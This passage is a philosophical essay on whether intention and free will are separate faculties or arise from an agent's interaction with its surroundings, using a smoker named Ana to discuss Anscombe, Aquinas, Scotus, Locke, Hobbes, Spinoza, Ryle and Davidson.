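# Intention and free will: separate faculties, or products of an agent's interaction with its environment?

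## What the question asks

Intention and free will are central topics in the philosophy of action, which asks what it is to do something rather than have it merely happen. To intend to do something is to be settled on doing it, now or later. Free will is the control over one's actions that makes it up to oneself what one does, and many philosophers hold that nobody deserves praise or blame without it. People commonly speak of both as parts of a person, as when they say that a neighbour has a strong will or a debtor has no intention of paying. Some philosophers take this fairly literally and describe the will as a faculty, a distinct power of the mind with its own kind of act. Others deny that any such faculty exists and hold that intention and freedom consist in how an agent's desires, values and abilities show in what it does in its surroundings.

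Ana decided on Sunday to give up smoking. On Monday evening she walks her usual way home, past the tobacconist where she has bought cigarettes for ten years. The shop is open and she has money with her. She wants a cigarette, but she also thinks she ought to stop and cares about being someone who has stopped. What does she intend as she comes up to the door, and what would have to be true for it to be up to her whether she goes in?

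Ana's craving is a desire, something she wants at the moment. Her view that quitting is worthwhile is part of her values, the things she judges worth pursuing or deeply cares about. Neither is obviously the same as her decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes a smoker who concludes that he ought to quit but decides to carry on, a standard case of akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement. He may share all of Ana's values, but only she has decided to quit, and philosophers disagree about what that difference consists of.

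### Three uses of "intention"

The word "intention" has three main uses, which the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe set out at the start of *Intention* (1957). When Ana says on Sunday, "I'm going to stop smoking", she expresses an intention for the future. On Monday, she crosses the street before she reaches the shop that sells cigarettes. If a friend asks why, she answers "to keep away from that shop", which gives the intention with which she crosses. The crossing is also an intentional action, something she does on purpose, unlike scuffing her shoe on the kerb.

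An action can be intentional under one description and not under another. When Ana crosses a road, she may also walk into view of a colleague she has not noticed. She crosses the road intentionally but does not intentionally show herself to the colleague, even though she does both with the same movements.

*Anscombe on the Expression of Intention* points out that in her first use Anscombe starts from expressing an intention, as in "I'm going for a walk", though readers commonly take her to start from having or forming one. Talk of having an intention suggests an item stored somewhere in Ana more strongly than the sentence she utters does. But the sentence raises a different puzzle, because the same form of words can also be a forecast. Ana might say "I'm not going in" and then, with a sigh, "I'm going to go in, I know myself." As two forecasts these would contradict each other. Anscombe allowed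 that a person might say both together, one expressing an intention and the other a belief, and she told such statements apart by what would justify them. Evidence about Ana's past supports the forecast, and her reasons for stopping support the intention.

Anscombe thought it implausible that the word "intention" has three separate meanings, as "bank" has two. *Anscombe and the Unity of Intention* (Melamed 2020) describes the choice as between three concepts that share a name and one concept used in three ways. Most philosophers accept the single concept, so they must explain what Ana's decision on Sunday has in common with her crossing on Monday. Their answer depends heavily on which they explain first. On Sunday night Ana has decided but has not yet taken any step, so it is natural to think of her intention as a state of mind that will later produce behaviour. Someone who starts with the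 crossing sees a purpose in the movement itself, and may doubt that a separate mental state is needed to explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a deep opposition between theories that explain intentional action by a mental state of intending and theories that do not.

### Two versions of free will

Philosophers agree more readily that free will is a kind of control than on what that control is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) gives two common answers, and a person can accept both. On the first, whether Ana goes in is up to her if she is able to do otherwise. On the second, it is up to her if she is the source of her action, so that it comes from her and not from something working on her. Timpe (2018), in *Leeway vs. Sourcehood Conceptions of Free Will*, calls these the leeway and sourcehood conceptions.

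In ordinary cases both conditions hold, but one can hold without the other. Suppose the tobacconist has locked up early and left the lights on. Ana, who does not know this, walks past because of her resolution. She could not have bought cigarettes there, yet walking past was her own doing. Now suppose the shop is open, but a random event in her brain, unconnected with anything she wants or thinks, settles whether she goes in. Two futures are open, but it is hard to see how she controls which one comes about. Timpe makes the general point that knowing what else could have happened does not explain why this happened.

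A defender of leeway can reply to the locked shop example that Ana was still free to try the door, or at least to choose to try it. This reply places freedom in the choice rather than the outward action. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual reason for doing so: success depends partly on things wholly beyond the agent's control, so it seems fairer to hold people responsible for their choices than for the results.

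Much of the debate about free will concerns determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix a single possible future. If determinism is true, the state of the world a century before Ana's birth, together with the laws, leaves only one possibility for Monday evening. Determinism is a stronger claim than that every event has a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* describes an example that Anscombe borrowed from the physicist Richard Feynman for her work on causation. A bomb is wired to a Geiger counter and goes off if the counter reaches a certain reading, which the radioactive material nearby may or may not produce. If the bomb explodes, the arrangement caused the explosion, though nothing settled beforehand that it would.

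Compatibilism is the view that free will could exist even if determinism were true. Incompatibilists deny this, and those of them who think people do have free will are called libertarians, a name unrelated to the political doctrine. A compatibilist need not believe in determinism. The American philosopher David Lewis thought determinism was false but still argued that an agent in a deterministic world could be able to act otherwise.

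Determinism threatens the two versions of free will in different ways. Peter van Inwagen and others use the Consequence Argument to challenge leeway. Ana has no say over events before her birth or over the laws of nature. If determinism is true, her action follows from these, so it is not up to her either. The worry about sourcehood is that Ana cannot be the real origin of an action whose sufficient causes were in place before she existed.

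Compatibilists have replies about both leeway and sourcehood. Some treat the ability to do otherwise as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. A glass is fragile even in a deterministic world where nobody ever strikes it. On sourcehood, the Stoic Chrysippus held that all human choices have determining causes, but that an action is still up to you when it comes about through you, from your own choice and view of the options. As Timpe stresses, choosing between leeway and sourcehood therefore does not commit a philosopher for or against compatibilism.

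### Two questions in one

Whether intention and free will are separate faculties or products of interaction is really two questions. The first is whether the intention or will of an agent, Ana, is something beyond her desires, values and beliefs and her ordinary abilities to act on them. The second is whether it lies wholly within her or partly in her interaction with her surroundings. If an exact physical duplicate of Ana on a different street must have the same intention and freedom, then these lie wholly within the agent. If the duplicate could differ from Ana, they lie partly in the interaction.

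The answers combine in four ways, and philosophers have defended views of each sort.

| | Wholly within the agent | Partly in dealings with surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Something over and above desires, values and beliefs | Acts of will; intentions as plans | Intending as being under way in an action; autonomy as responsiveness to others |
| Nothing over and above them | Intention as desire plus belief; freedom as acting on one's strongest desire | Freedom as ordinary abilities in the right surroundings |

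Volitionists such as Carl Ginet and Hugh McCann belong in the top left box. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, they trace action to volitions, which are uncaused acts of willing. Michael Bratman belongs in the same box for a different reason. He takes an intention to be a planning attitude that resists reconsideration and guides further reasoning. He argues that even Ana's strongest desire would not be an intention, because a desire need not commit her to anything.

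Donald Davidson's early theory, at the bottom left, is that an intention consists of a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. On free will, Thomas Hobbes held that an agent determines her own action when her strongest desires cause it.

In the right-hand column, Kadri Vihvelin holds that freedom consists of a bundle of abilities plus the right kind of surroundings, with no further power of will. Michael Thompson holds that someone who intends to do something is already on the way to doing it, however slightly, so an intention is not a static state of mind. Andrea Westlund argues that autonomy, a close relative of free will, requires a responsiveness to other people that can't be described by listing one person's attitudes.

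The table is a rough guide, and some views don't fit it well. Barandiaran and colleagues, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, credit even bacteria with a minimal agency because they regulate their own exchanges with the environment. This view plainly belongs in the right-hand column. But on this account a bacterium has no mental representations, so it may have no desires or beliefs, in which case we can't ask whether its agency is something over and above them. A philosopher may also put intention and free will in different boxes.

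An intention can be internal to an agent without being separate. On Davidson's early theory, Ana's intention is inside her, but it cannot be present or absent independently of her desire and belief, any more than a fist can exist without a closed hand. An intention can also be more than a desire without being separate. Bratman takes his planning attitude to involve desire, and he does not need a special organ of willing to produce it. The faculty view makes the further claim that there is a distinct power with its own acts. A good argument against such a power therefore does not refute most of the left-hand column, and it does not by itself give a reason to look for intention in the agent's environment.

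### Causes and constituents

"Arises from interaction" also has two meanings. It can mean that an agent's interaction with its environment causes an intention, or that the interaction is part of what the intention is. Philosophers call the second relation constitutive dependence. For example, a sculptor causes a statue to exist, while the bronze partly constitutes it.

Everyone in this debate can accept that surroundings have causal influence, and some evidence supports Ana's case. *Naturalistic Tobacco Retail Exposure and Smoking Outcomes in Adults Who Smoke Cigarettes* followed daily smokers for 14 days with location tracking and repeated questionnaires. The smokers reported more craving and smoked more on days when they came near more tobacco retailers than usual. *Tobacco retail availability and smoking behaviours among patients seeking treatment* cites earlier research that found smokers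 were more likely to relapse if they lived closer to a tobacco outlet.

These are correlations, and they may arise because people who crave a cigarette walk towards shops. *Using Ecological Momentary Assessment, Geolocation Tracking, and Neuroimaging*, the protocol for a further study, acknowledges that location tracking alone cannot settle which causes which. It cites an online experiment in which smokers reported more craving after seeing cigarette promotions than after seeing other images. Even perfect causal evidence would leave the philosophical question open, because someone who believes in a separate will can accept that shop displays make it harder to exercise.

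A similar distinction matters in research on how people understand one another. De Jaegher, Di Paolo and Gallagher (2010), in *Can social interaction constitute social cognition?*, separate three roles that interaction might play. A contextual factor affects the thing being studied, an enabling factor is necessary for it to occur, and a constitutive factor is part of it. For Ana, the window display is contextual. Having learned to talk and plan with other people is probably enabling, since she could hardly have resolved to quit without it. Herschbach, in *On the role of social interaction in social cognition*, objects that the three roles are not clearly distinct. This objection has some force when an outside factor operates continuously. For example, it is not obvious whether the oxygen around a candle causes the flame or is part of the burning.

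The duplicate in another street gives a partial test. A causal influence makes a difference to Ana only by reaching her and changing something in her, but a constitutive factor need not do either. Suppose the tobacconist locks the door while Ana is still around the corner. Nothing in her has changed, but she can no longer buy cigarettes there, so that ability, at least, depends constitutively on her surroundings. Philosophers on the right-hand side of the table hold that her intention, or the freedom that matters for responsibility, also depends constitutively on her surroundings, and those on the left disagree.

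### Four kinds of thing

Much disagreement about intention and free will stems from different views of what kind of thing each is. The four main views differ most clearly in how they describe Ana at noon on Tuesday, when she is absorbed in her work and not thinking about cigarettes. Most people would say she still intends to stop smoking.

If the will is a faculty, it is a power that Ana always has and sometimes exercises. She exercised it on Sunday when she made her choice about smoking. She need not be exercising it on that matter at noon on Tuesday, so a defender of faculties has to explain her continuing intention as something the earlier act left behind.

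A mental state is a condition of mind that can last for a stretch of time. Ana can believe for years that Lisbon is in Portugal, for example, without dwelling on it. If her intention is also a mental state, it lasts from Sunday until she carries it out or gives it up. Such a state does not require a separate faculty.

A disposition is a property defined by what a thing would do under certain conditions. Calling Ana's intention a disposition means, for example, that she would refuse a cigarette if a colleague offered her one, and would feel she had slipped if she accepted. She can have the disposition at noon even if no colleague comes by. The idea that intentions are dispositions has appealed to both sides of the debate because a disposition belongs to its bearer but can't be described without mentioning circumstances outside the bearer.

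A relation holds between two or more things. Being a tenant, for example, relates a person to a landlord and a flat. If intention is a relation, then Ana's condition at noon is not enough to make it true that she intends, at noon, to stop smoking. Its truth might also depend on what she is in the middle of doing, the cigarettes she threw out on Sunday, or a promise she made to her sister.

The candidates can overlap. Bratman's planning state comes with a disposition to stick to the plan, and many philosophers would describe states such as belief and desire partly by what they dispose people to do. An answer for intention also need not apply to free will. One could consistently hold that Ana's intention is a state of her mind and that her freedom to walk past the shop is a relation between her and the street.

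## The will as a separate power, and the objections to it

The Dominican friar Thomas Aquinas gave the classic account of the will as a faculty in *Summa Theologiae*, the theology textbook he left unfinished at his death in 1274.

### Aquinas's division of the mind

Aquinas explained human choice by contrast with animals. A sheep that sees a wolf judges by instinct that it should be avoided, and cannot judge otherwise. A person can compare different judgments of the same thing. Ana can think of a cigarette as a relief, an expense or a danger, and reason does not force her to settle on any one of these. Aquinas thought that a being who compares goods in this way has a kind of desire that responds to the comparison, which he called the will. He distinguished it from the appetites that people share with animals, which respond to what the senses present.

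This will is not free in every respect. The question on the will in the *Summa Theologiae* compares it with the intellect, which must accept first principles. In the same way, everyone wants to be happy without choosing to. Some means are also necessary, since anyone who wills to cross the sea must will to take a ship. But a person can be happy without most particular things, so those things do not compel the will.

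Intellect and will also move each other. The intellect presents something as good and so gives the will an end to pursue. The will sets the intellect to work, as when someone decides to learn a craft. This seems to start a regress, because each act of will needs an earlier act of understanding, which would need an earlier act of will, and so on. Aquinas stopped the regress at the intellect, because a person can come to have an idea without first willing to. Ana, for example, can notice a lit shop window without deciding to. Aquinas held that the first act of understanding ultimately comes from God.

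Aquinas did not count free will as a power in addition to intellect and will. He held that a single power both understands some things immediately and reaches others by reasoning, and that, similarly, a single power both wants an end and chooses the means to it. *The indetermination of reason and the role of the will* describes freedom in Aquinas as intellect and will working as a unit, without a third power.

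Aquinas held that intention belongs to the will too, although we use reason to work out how a means leads to an end. In the article *Whether intention is an act of the intellect or of the will*, he distinguished simply wanting health from intending it, which is wanting to reach it by means of something else. In his terms, Ana has wanted to be healthy for years, but began to intend it when she set out to become healthy by giving up smoking.

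### From Scotus to agent causation

Aquinas tied the will closely to what the intellect presents as good. John Duns Scotus, a Franciscan who wrote a generation later, gave the will more independence from the intellect. He contrasted natural powers, which act in one way whenever the conditions are right, with the will, which can act or refrain in the same conditions. Fire burns dry straw next to it, but Ana could choose either way with exactly the same thoughts and cravings, and even as she chooses one option she keeps the power to choose the other. Scotus thought that a person can decline to will even her own happiness, though she cannot will to be miserable.

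The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid defended a similar power in his *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788). He held that the cause of a free choice is the person who makes it, and that motives influence her as advice does. Advice may be good or bad, and she may find it hard to ignore, but she is still the one who acts on it.

Present-day defenders disagree about what is basic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, volitionists such as Ginet and McCann treat the uncaused act of will as basic. For them, a bodily movement is an action if a volition causes it in the right way, while the volition is an act by its own nature. Timothy O'Connor treats the agent as basic. On his theory of agent causation, Ana herself, a person who lasts through time, causes something to happen, and this is not just one event in her causing another. E. J. Lowe's theory has elements of both. All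 four believe that people have a power to start actions, that this power does not reduce to being moved by reasons or intentions, and that someone may even act for no reason at all.

Most philosophers of action accept an event-causal theory instead. They hold that an action is an event which the agent's desires, beliefs and intentions cause in the right way. Defenders of a separate power give three main arguments that such a theory is incomplete.

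### Equal options

Suppose Ana goes to a chemist for nicotine gum and finds two identical packs side by side. She takes one of them. A defender of the will can argue as follows:

1. Sometimes everything that an agent wants and believes favours two options equally.
2. She can still choose one of them, and the choice is her own.
3. If her desires and beliefs alone settled her choices, nothing would settle this one.
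4. So something else settles it, and this is her power to choose.

The example is very old, and it was at first used to argue against free choice. The question on choice in the *Summa Theologiae* includes an objection about a hungry man who has two equally appetising portions of food at equal distances and moves towards neither. The objector infers that people can choose only what seems better to them, and so choose of necessity. Aquinas replied that the man can look for some way in which one portion is better, and his will then inclines to that one. On this view a tie need not last, because people have some control over what they attend to.

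The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza, who denied that anyone has free will, accepted that the man would starve, and added that he did not know whether to call him a man or an ass. This is less absurd than it sounds, because Spinoza was describing someone who perceives only his hunger and thirst and the food and drink, while real shoppers perceive much more.

A critic of the will can therefore say that something trivial breaks the tie at the chemist's. One pack may be slightly nearer Ana's hand, she may usually take the one on the right, or a small fluctuation in her brain may settle it. None of these is a will, and none gives her a reason to prefer that pack. The defender can object that a fluctuation would make the outcome luck and not choice. That seems to matter little in the case of the gum, because Ana chose to buy gum and does not care which pack she gets.

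The argument is more persuasive for serious choices in which the reasons are inconclusive rather than balanced. Someone choosing between staying near her parents and taking a job abroad may find that raising the salary slightly still does not decide it. Aquinas's general account fits such cases well. Every particular good lacks something, and she can dwell on what each option offers or on what it lacks, so she is not compelled to choose either. It would be odd to explain her choice by a twitch. But this shows only that her reasons did not dictate the result. Perhaps the way she weighed them and the considerations she kept returning to settled it. If so, choosing is the last step of her deliberation and needs no power beyond those she used to deliberate.

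### Acting against one's better judgement

On Thursday Ana's resolution fails. She still thinks she ought to walk on, but she goes in and buys a packet. She acts intentionally, since nobody forces her, and she asks for her usual brand and counts her change. This could not happen if people's judgements about what is best always settled what they did intentionally. Something other than her judgement must settle what she does, and the defender says it is her will.

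This argument fits Scotus's view of the will better than Aquinas's. Aquinas could explain many lapses by saying that the sensory appetite resists reason. But he also accepted that people sometimes sin out of resolute malice, knowingly choosing evil, which is hard to explain if choice follows what the intellect judges best. Such choices are possible on Scotus's view because the will can reject the intellect's judgment.

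John Locke, in *An essay concerning human understanding* (1689), offered an explanation that needs no such power. He described a drunkard who sees that he is losing his health and money, and admits that both matter far more than wine and tavern talk. Between bouts he resolves to stop, but at the usual hour he feels uneasy without his companions and his drink, and he goes back to the tavern. Locke concluded that acknowledging a greater good does not move people unless they also feel uneasy at its absence, and the drunkard misses his friends more than he misses his health. In the first edition Locke had followed the common opinion that the greater good determines the will, but he gave it up after thinking further about examples of this kind.

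Ana's lapse shows that a person can judge an action best and still not be moved to do it. A strong craving explains this at least as well as a separate will does.

Monday, when she walked past the shop with the craving at its height, is harder to explain. A follower of Hobbes or Locke will say that her desire to stop must have been stronger. Reid objected that such claims risk being empty. If the strongest desire is by definition the one she acts on, its strength does not explain why she acted on it. If it is the one she feels most intensely, then people do sometimes act against their strongest desire. The critic of the will could instead measure a desire's strength by how often it wins over many occasions. That measure is reasonable, but it allows exceptions, and Monday may be one. Something else, such as attention, tiredness or a fixed policy, would then have to explain the exception, and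 a defender of the will could propose effort of will as another explanation.

Locke himself distinguished willing from desiring. He imagined arguing for something at the request of someone he could not refuse, while hoping that his arguments would fail. His will and his desire would then conflict. The example shows that wanting an outcome is different from setting oneself to do something. It does not show that he would act without any desire, since he would presumably want to oblige the person who asked.

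### The disappearing agent

On the event-causal theory, Ana's desire to stop smoking and her belief about nicotine gum cause her hand to reach for the shelf. Some philosophers complain that this leaves nothing for Ana to do. David Velleman gave the complaint its best-known form in 1992, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the debate that followed. His argument runs roughly like this:

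1. When an action is fully a person's own, she takes part in producing it.
2. On the event-causal theory, her part consists entirely in her mental states causing her movements.
3. She could disown any of those states, as Ana disowns her craving, and it could still cause her to move.
4. So causation by such states does not amount to her taking part.

Believers in agent causation say the missing ingredient is the agent herself, as a cause in her own right. Velleman did not accept this, and looked instead for a mental attitude that no agent could disown. He proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. If Ana steps back from her craving to ask whether she has good reason to act on it, her desire to act in accordance with reasons is already motivating her. Velleman therefore thought this desire could play the role of the agent.

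Alfred Mele thinks that Velleman was solving a problem that does not exist. A desire cannot be the agent, because it does not deliberate, decide or act, as agents do. Saying that a desire plays the agent's role is at best a metaphor. Someone who disowns a motive can also still take part in the action it leads to. Ana took part in buying the cigarettes on Thursday, though in a defective way. For Mele, a human agent is just a human being who acts. The event-causal theory is meant to explain what it is to act intentionally, and he thinks it can leave free or wholehearted action to another theory.

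This seems right about Thursday. A different example, from Donald Davidson, causes the event-causal theory more trouble. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and intends to loosen his grip. The intention unnerves him so much that his hand loosens by itself. His mental states caused the movement he intended, but he did not perform the action of letting go. Event-causal theorists answer that the intention has to cause the movement in the right way, but they have found it very difficult to say what that way is.

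Adding a volition does not help, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom* points out that the climber's act of willing might shake him just as his intention did, which would leave Locke's theory with the same gap. Agent causation correctly implies that the climber did not act, since he did not exercise his power to let go. But it takes for granted the difference between acting and merely undergoing something, which is the difference that needed explaining.

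Agent causation also faces objections. C. D. Broad asked how something that exists the whole time could explain why its effect happens at one moment rather than another. Davidson thought that citing the agent as a cause explains nothing. Randolph Clarke discusses the further worry that things have their causal powers because of their properties, so causation by Ana would really be causation by her having certain properties. A defender can fairly answer Broad by pointing to Ana's reasons, since she had no occasion to choose until the shop came into view. The worry about properties is more serious, because if Ana's power depends on features of her mind and brain, it is natural to think that those features cause her choice.

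### Spinoza and Hobbes

Spinoza rejected mental faculties altogether. In Part 2, Proposition 48 of his *Ethics* (1677), he argued that the mind contains no absolute or free will, and that a cause determines each act of willing, an earlier cause determines that one, and so on without end. In a note, he added that the supposed faculties of understanding, desiring and loving are likewise either fictions or general terms formed from particular cases. He compared the relation between "the will" and particular volitions to that between stoniness and particular stones. On this analogy, the will is no more a separate thing that produces volitions than stoniness is a separate thing that produces stones.

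Spinoza used "will" to mean the power to affirm or deny, and argued that even this does not need its own kind of act. Someone who understands that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles already affirms it. He thought that people who seem to suspend judgement are only noticing that they do not understand the matter well enough. He concluded that will and understanding are the same thing.

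Scotus and Ginet deny that every volition has a cause, so that claim will not persuade them. The comparison with stoniness does not depend on the claim and is a greater threat to their view. Their best reply is that some general words, such as "solubility", name real powers, which a thing has even when it is not exercising them. This answers the charge that the will is a mere word, but it does not show that all of Ana's decisions come from a single source, just as the fact that salt and sugar both dissolve does not show that they dissolve by the same mechanism.

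Thomas Hobbes reached a similar conclusion in *Leviathan* (1651) by describing how people deliberate. As Ana nears the shop, she wants to go in, then fears what will follow, then wants to go in again. For Hobbes, her will is the last appetite or aversion before she acts or refrains from acting. He held that the will is an act, not a faculty, and that any animal that deliberates has it. He also objected to the medieval view that the will is a rational appetite, arguing that if it were, no voluntary act could be against reason, and some plainly are.

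Aquinas has a good answer. In the *Summa Theologiae*, he says that the will can only pursue something "under the aspect of good". This is a weak condition, because Ana can buy the packet as something pleasant without thinking it the best thing to do. A rational appetite can therefore lead her against her better judgement, though resolute malice remains hard for Aquinas to explain.

Decisions made in advance are also a problem for Hobbes's account. He said that if a man once had a will to do something but in the end did not do it, what he had was properly only an inclination. Ana decided on Sunday to refuse cigarettes on Thursday, but on Thursday she gave in. By Hobbes's definition, she had only an inclination on Sunday, as did a friend who vaguely liked the idea of stopping one day. Most people would say that only Ana had made up her mind.

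### Locke on powers and agents

Locke's criticism is the most careful of the early ones, because he accepted that the mind has powers and objected only to treating them as "distinct agents" that give orders to one another and obey them. Philosophers did this when they said that the will commands, or that it follows what the understanding dictates. Locke remarked that we might as well say that the singing faculty sings and the dancing faculty dances. He compared this with the medicine of his day, in which a digestive faculty supposedly explained how the stomach digests meat. This amounts to saying that the ability to digest digested the meat. In Locke's view, it is the person who sings, dances and chooses, and the powers are only the person's abilities to do these things.

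From this Locke argued that asking whether the will is free makes as little sense as asking whether someone's sleep is swift or his virtue square. He took the will to be a power to direct one's thoughts and movements, and freedom to be a power to do something or not, depending on what one wills. Only agents have powers, he thought, so one power cannot have another, and the proper question is whether the person is free.

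Locke illustrated the difference between acting voluntarily and being free with a man whom others carry, asleep, into a room with somebody he has been longing to see. They lock the door. When he wakes, he is glad of the company and stays. He stays voluntarily, since he prefers staying to going, but he is not free to leave. Locke inferred that freedom belongs to the person, not to the act of willing. Here it depends partly on whether the door is locked, as Ana's ability to buy cigarettes depended partly on whether the tobacconist had locked up.

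Someone who believes in free will can accept all this and ask instead whether the man in the locked room is free to will to leave. Locke saw that people usually meant this, and he divided the question in two. One is whether a person can avoid willing either way, and he thought that she generally cannot. If you suggest to a walking man that he stop, he will either stop or carry on, and whichever he does will follow from his willing it.

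Gottfried Leibniz objected that people often put off deciding, which leaves things as they are without anyone having willed it. His example, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was the judges of the Areopagus in ancient Athens, who could not settle a case and adjourned it for a hundred years. In the fifth edition Locke limited his claim to actions proposed "as presently to be done". The encyclopedia suggests that he may also have meant only actions already in progress. The walker has to keep taking steps, but someone sitting in a chair can stay there without deciding to.

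The other version of the question is whether a person can will whichever option she pleases. Locke called this absurd, because it asks whether someone can will what she wills. He argued that anyone who takes it seriously must suppose an endless series of acts of will, each determined by another. Most scholars think he was denying that people are free to will. A minority think he took the answer to be trivially yes, just as a thief can trivially steal what he steals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the minority's case in detail.

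On the majority's reading, the regress depends on Locke's definition of freedom as the power to do what one wills. If we apply that definition to willing itself, each free act of will depends on another. Scotus and Reid would not apply it to willing. For them, Ana chooses freely if she can choose either way, and she does not first have to choose to choose. Locke cannot use the regress against this kind of freedom, though he could fairly ask why anyone should believe that people have it.

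### Ryle's regress

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle used the regress against volitions in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), as part of a wider attack on the idea that hidden mental events cause intelligent behaviour. According to the theory of volitions, Ana's reaching for the gum is voluntary because an act of will caused it. Ryle asked whether the act of will is itself voluntary. If it is, an earlier act of will must have caused it, and so on without end. If it is not, it is hard to see how it could make the reaching voluntary. He also remarked that nobody ever reports having performed a certain number of acts of will before lunch, which is strange if everything people do voluntarily begins with one.

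Volitionists reply that a volition makes bodily movements voluntary, but nothing further has to make the volition voluntary, because it is a basic act, an act by its own nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ryle's regress argument arguably begs the question for this reason, and this seems correct. Ryle assumed that whatever explains why bodily actions are voluntary must also explain why volitions are, and volitionists need not agree. His remark that nobody reports how many volitions they performed before lunch is weaker still, since people also tend not to notice how often they shift their weight.

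A theory of the will was supposed to explain how Ana controls what she does, but on this reply she controls it through acts whose own control has no explanation. O'Connor, who also opposes the event-causal theory, objects that if nothing causes her volition, not even Ana, then she seems to be merely the person in whom it occurs. The reply also conflicts with neuroscience. Most philosophers today assume that volitions, if they exist, are events in the brain, and no brain events seem to be entirely uncaused. On O'Connor's own view, agents do cause something, so they are more than the place where it occurs, but then the difficulties about agent causation return.

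Mele can treat decisions as actions without either of these theories. He suggests that someone who is making up her mind usually intends to settle the question. Ana sat down on Sunday intending to settle whether to stop smoking, and she settled it. She therefore made a decision intentionally, even though she had no earlier intention to decide in favour of stopping. An event-causal theorist can accept this account, which also avoids the regress provided that Ana did not need to decide to take up the question. People often don't need to, because something that happens to them, such as a persistent cough, raises the question.

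Pamela Hieronymi thinks people control their decisions differently from how they control their limbs. Ana raises her arm at will, but she controls her decisions by forming and revising her view of what to do. If Hieronymi is right, Ryle and the volitionists were both mistaken to ask whether a decision is voluntary in the same sense as raising an arm.

### How much of the will survives

Locke's argument against treating the will as an agent seems sound, but it is less clear that anyone important made this mistake. Aquinas did compare the will to a king who directs the governors of his cities, which suggests that the will is itself an agent. But he also wrote, in the *Summa Theologiae*'s question on free will, that "by his free-will man moves himself to act", and there the agent is the man. Reid's whole theory is about what persons can do. O'Connor's agent cause is Ana, who is a person and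 not a power, so Locke's objection hardly applies to his view.

Locke's own account gives the will a substantial role. In the first edition of the *Essay* he treated willing as a kind of preferring, which he explained as being more pleased with one thing than another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he gave this up from the second edition onwards. He had noticed that a man might prefer flying to walking yet never will to fly, because people only will what they take to be in their power. He came to describe willing as a kind of command that the mind gives to itself or the body. On this later account the will is a distinct power with its own kind of act, which is all a faculty needs to be. Locke also credited people with a power to hold off from satisfying a desire while they consider it. Ana uses that power if she stops outside the shop to think.

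How distinct the will is from other powers remains uncertain. Walking and dancing are different abilities, but someone who loses the use of her legs loses both. Sight and hearing are more strongly distinct, since a person can lose one and keep the other. Nearly everyone can accept that choosing differs from desiring and judging as dancing differs from walking, but those who defend the will as a separate power usually want a distinction closer to the one between sight and hearing.

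Their three main arguments do not show that the will is a separate power. Something besides Ana's reasons has to break the tie at the chemist's shelf, but it need not be the same thing that got her past the tobacconist. When she lapsed on Thursday, she was moved by something other than her judgment of what was best, but a craving is enough to explain that. The disappearing-agent argument, if it succeeds at all, shows that Ana as a whole person does something that her separate mental states do not, which is no reason to divide her into more parts. Better evidence would come from people who still want things and judge what is best, but can no longer decide to do anything. Experiments would be needed to find out whether the brain contains a mechanism that can fail in this way.

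## Whether intention is more than desire and belief

When Ana decided on Sunday to stop smoking, she had wanted to stop for years and knew that refusing cigarettes was the way to do it. Her decision either gave her a new state of mind, an intention, or only rearranged the desires and beliefs she already had. A philosopher can hold the first view without believing that the will is a separate power.

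### Davidson's two accounts

In a 1963 paper, Donald Davidson treated talk of intentions as talk of desires, beliefs and actions, but in a 1978 paper he decided that this was not enough. *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001) reprints both papers.

On Davidson's 1963 account, someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and believes that her action is of that kind. The attitude may be a desire, a sense of duty or a passing whim. Davidson called the attitude and the belief together the primary reason, and held that it causes the action. For example, Ana crosses the road because she wants to keep away from cigarettes and believes that crossing will help. Adding that she crosses "with the intention of keeping away from the shop" redescribes the crossing in terms of that desire and belief. Davidson held that the phrase "the intention with which"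 contributes to the meaning of the whole sentence without naming a state, an event or anything else, much as "sake" does in "for her sister's sake".

Davidson insisted on causation because people often have reasons they do not act on. Ana might also want more exercise and know that crossing lengthens her walk, but that might not be why she crosses. He thought we could not explain the "because" in "she crossed because she wanted to avoid the shop" unless the desire was a cause of the crossing.

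Intention is harder to explain as desire and belief on Sunday night, when Ana has done nothing yet and there is no action to redescribe. Davidson called this pure intending. He pointed out that someone may intend to build a squirrel house without having deliberated about it, and may never start building. If a man digs a pit with the intention of trapping a tiger, perhaps there is only the digging, a desire and a belief. But if he intends to trap a tiger and has not yet acted, it is hard to deny that he is in some state of mind.

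Pure intending also seems to continue once action begins. Davidson gives the example of writing the word "action". While he writes the "a", he has yet to write the rest, and his attitude toward writing the whole word seems the same as it was just before he began. Almost everything people do takes time, so something like pure intending accompanies nearly all of it.

Speaks (2009), in *Davidson on pure intending*, asks why the state could not simply be a desire and belief of the kind Davidson described in 1963. The question is fair because the argument so far shows only that Ana is in some state on Sunday night. Part of the answer is that people can want to do something, and believe they can do it, without intending to. Davidson wanted to go to London the following week and thought he could, but did not intend to, because the trip would interfere with things he wanted more. Likewise, Ana wants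 a cigarette and believes that the tobacconist sells them, but does not thereby intend to buy any.

Davidson rejected the idea that an intention is a belief about what one will do. A man who presses hard on his pen to make ten legible carbon copies may doubt that the tenth will be legible, but if he is making ten legible copies, he is doing so intentionally. Reasons for intending also differ from reasons for believing. An approaching squall gives a sailor a reason to shorten sail, but is not by itself evidence that he will.

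Davidson proposed in 1978 that an intention is a judgement about what is desirable. Someone who wants to eat something sweet holds that eating it would be desirable in so far as it is sweet, and can also hold that eating it would be undesirable in so far as it is poisonous. To intend to eat it is to make what Davidson called an all-out judgement, that eating it is desirable given everything one believes about the situation. He therefore treated intention as more than mere desire, though he put it in the same broad family as desires.

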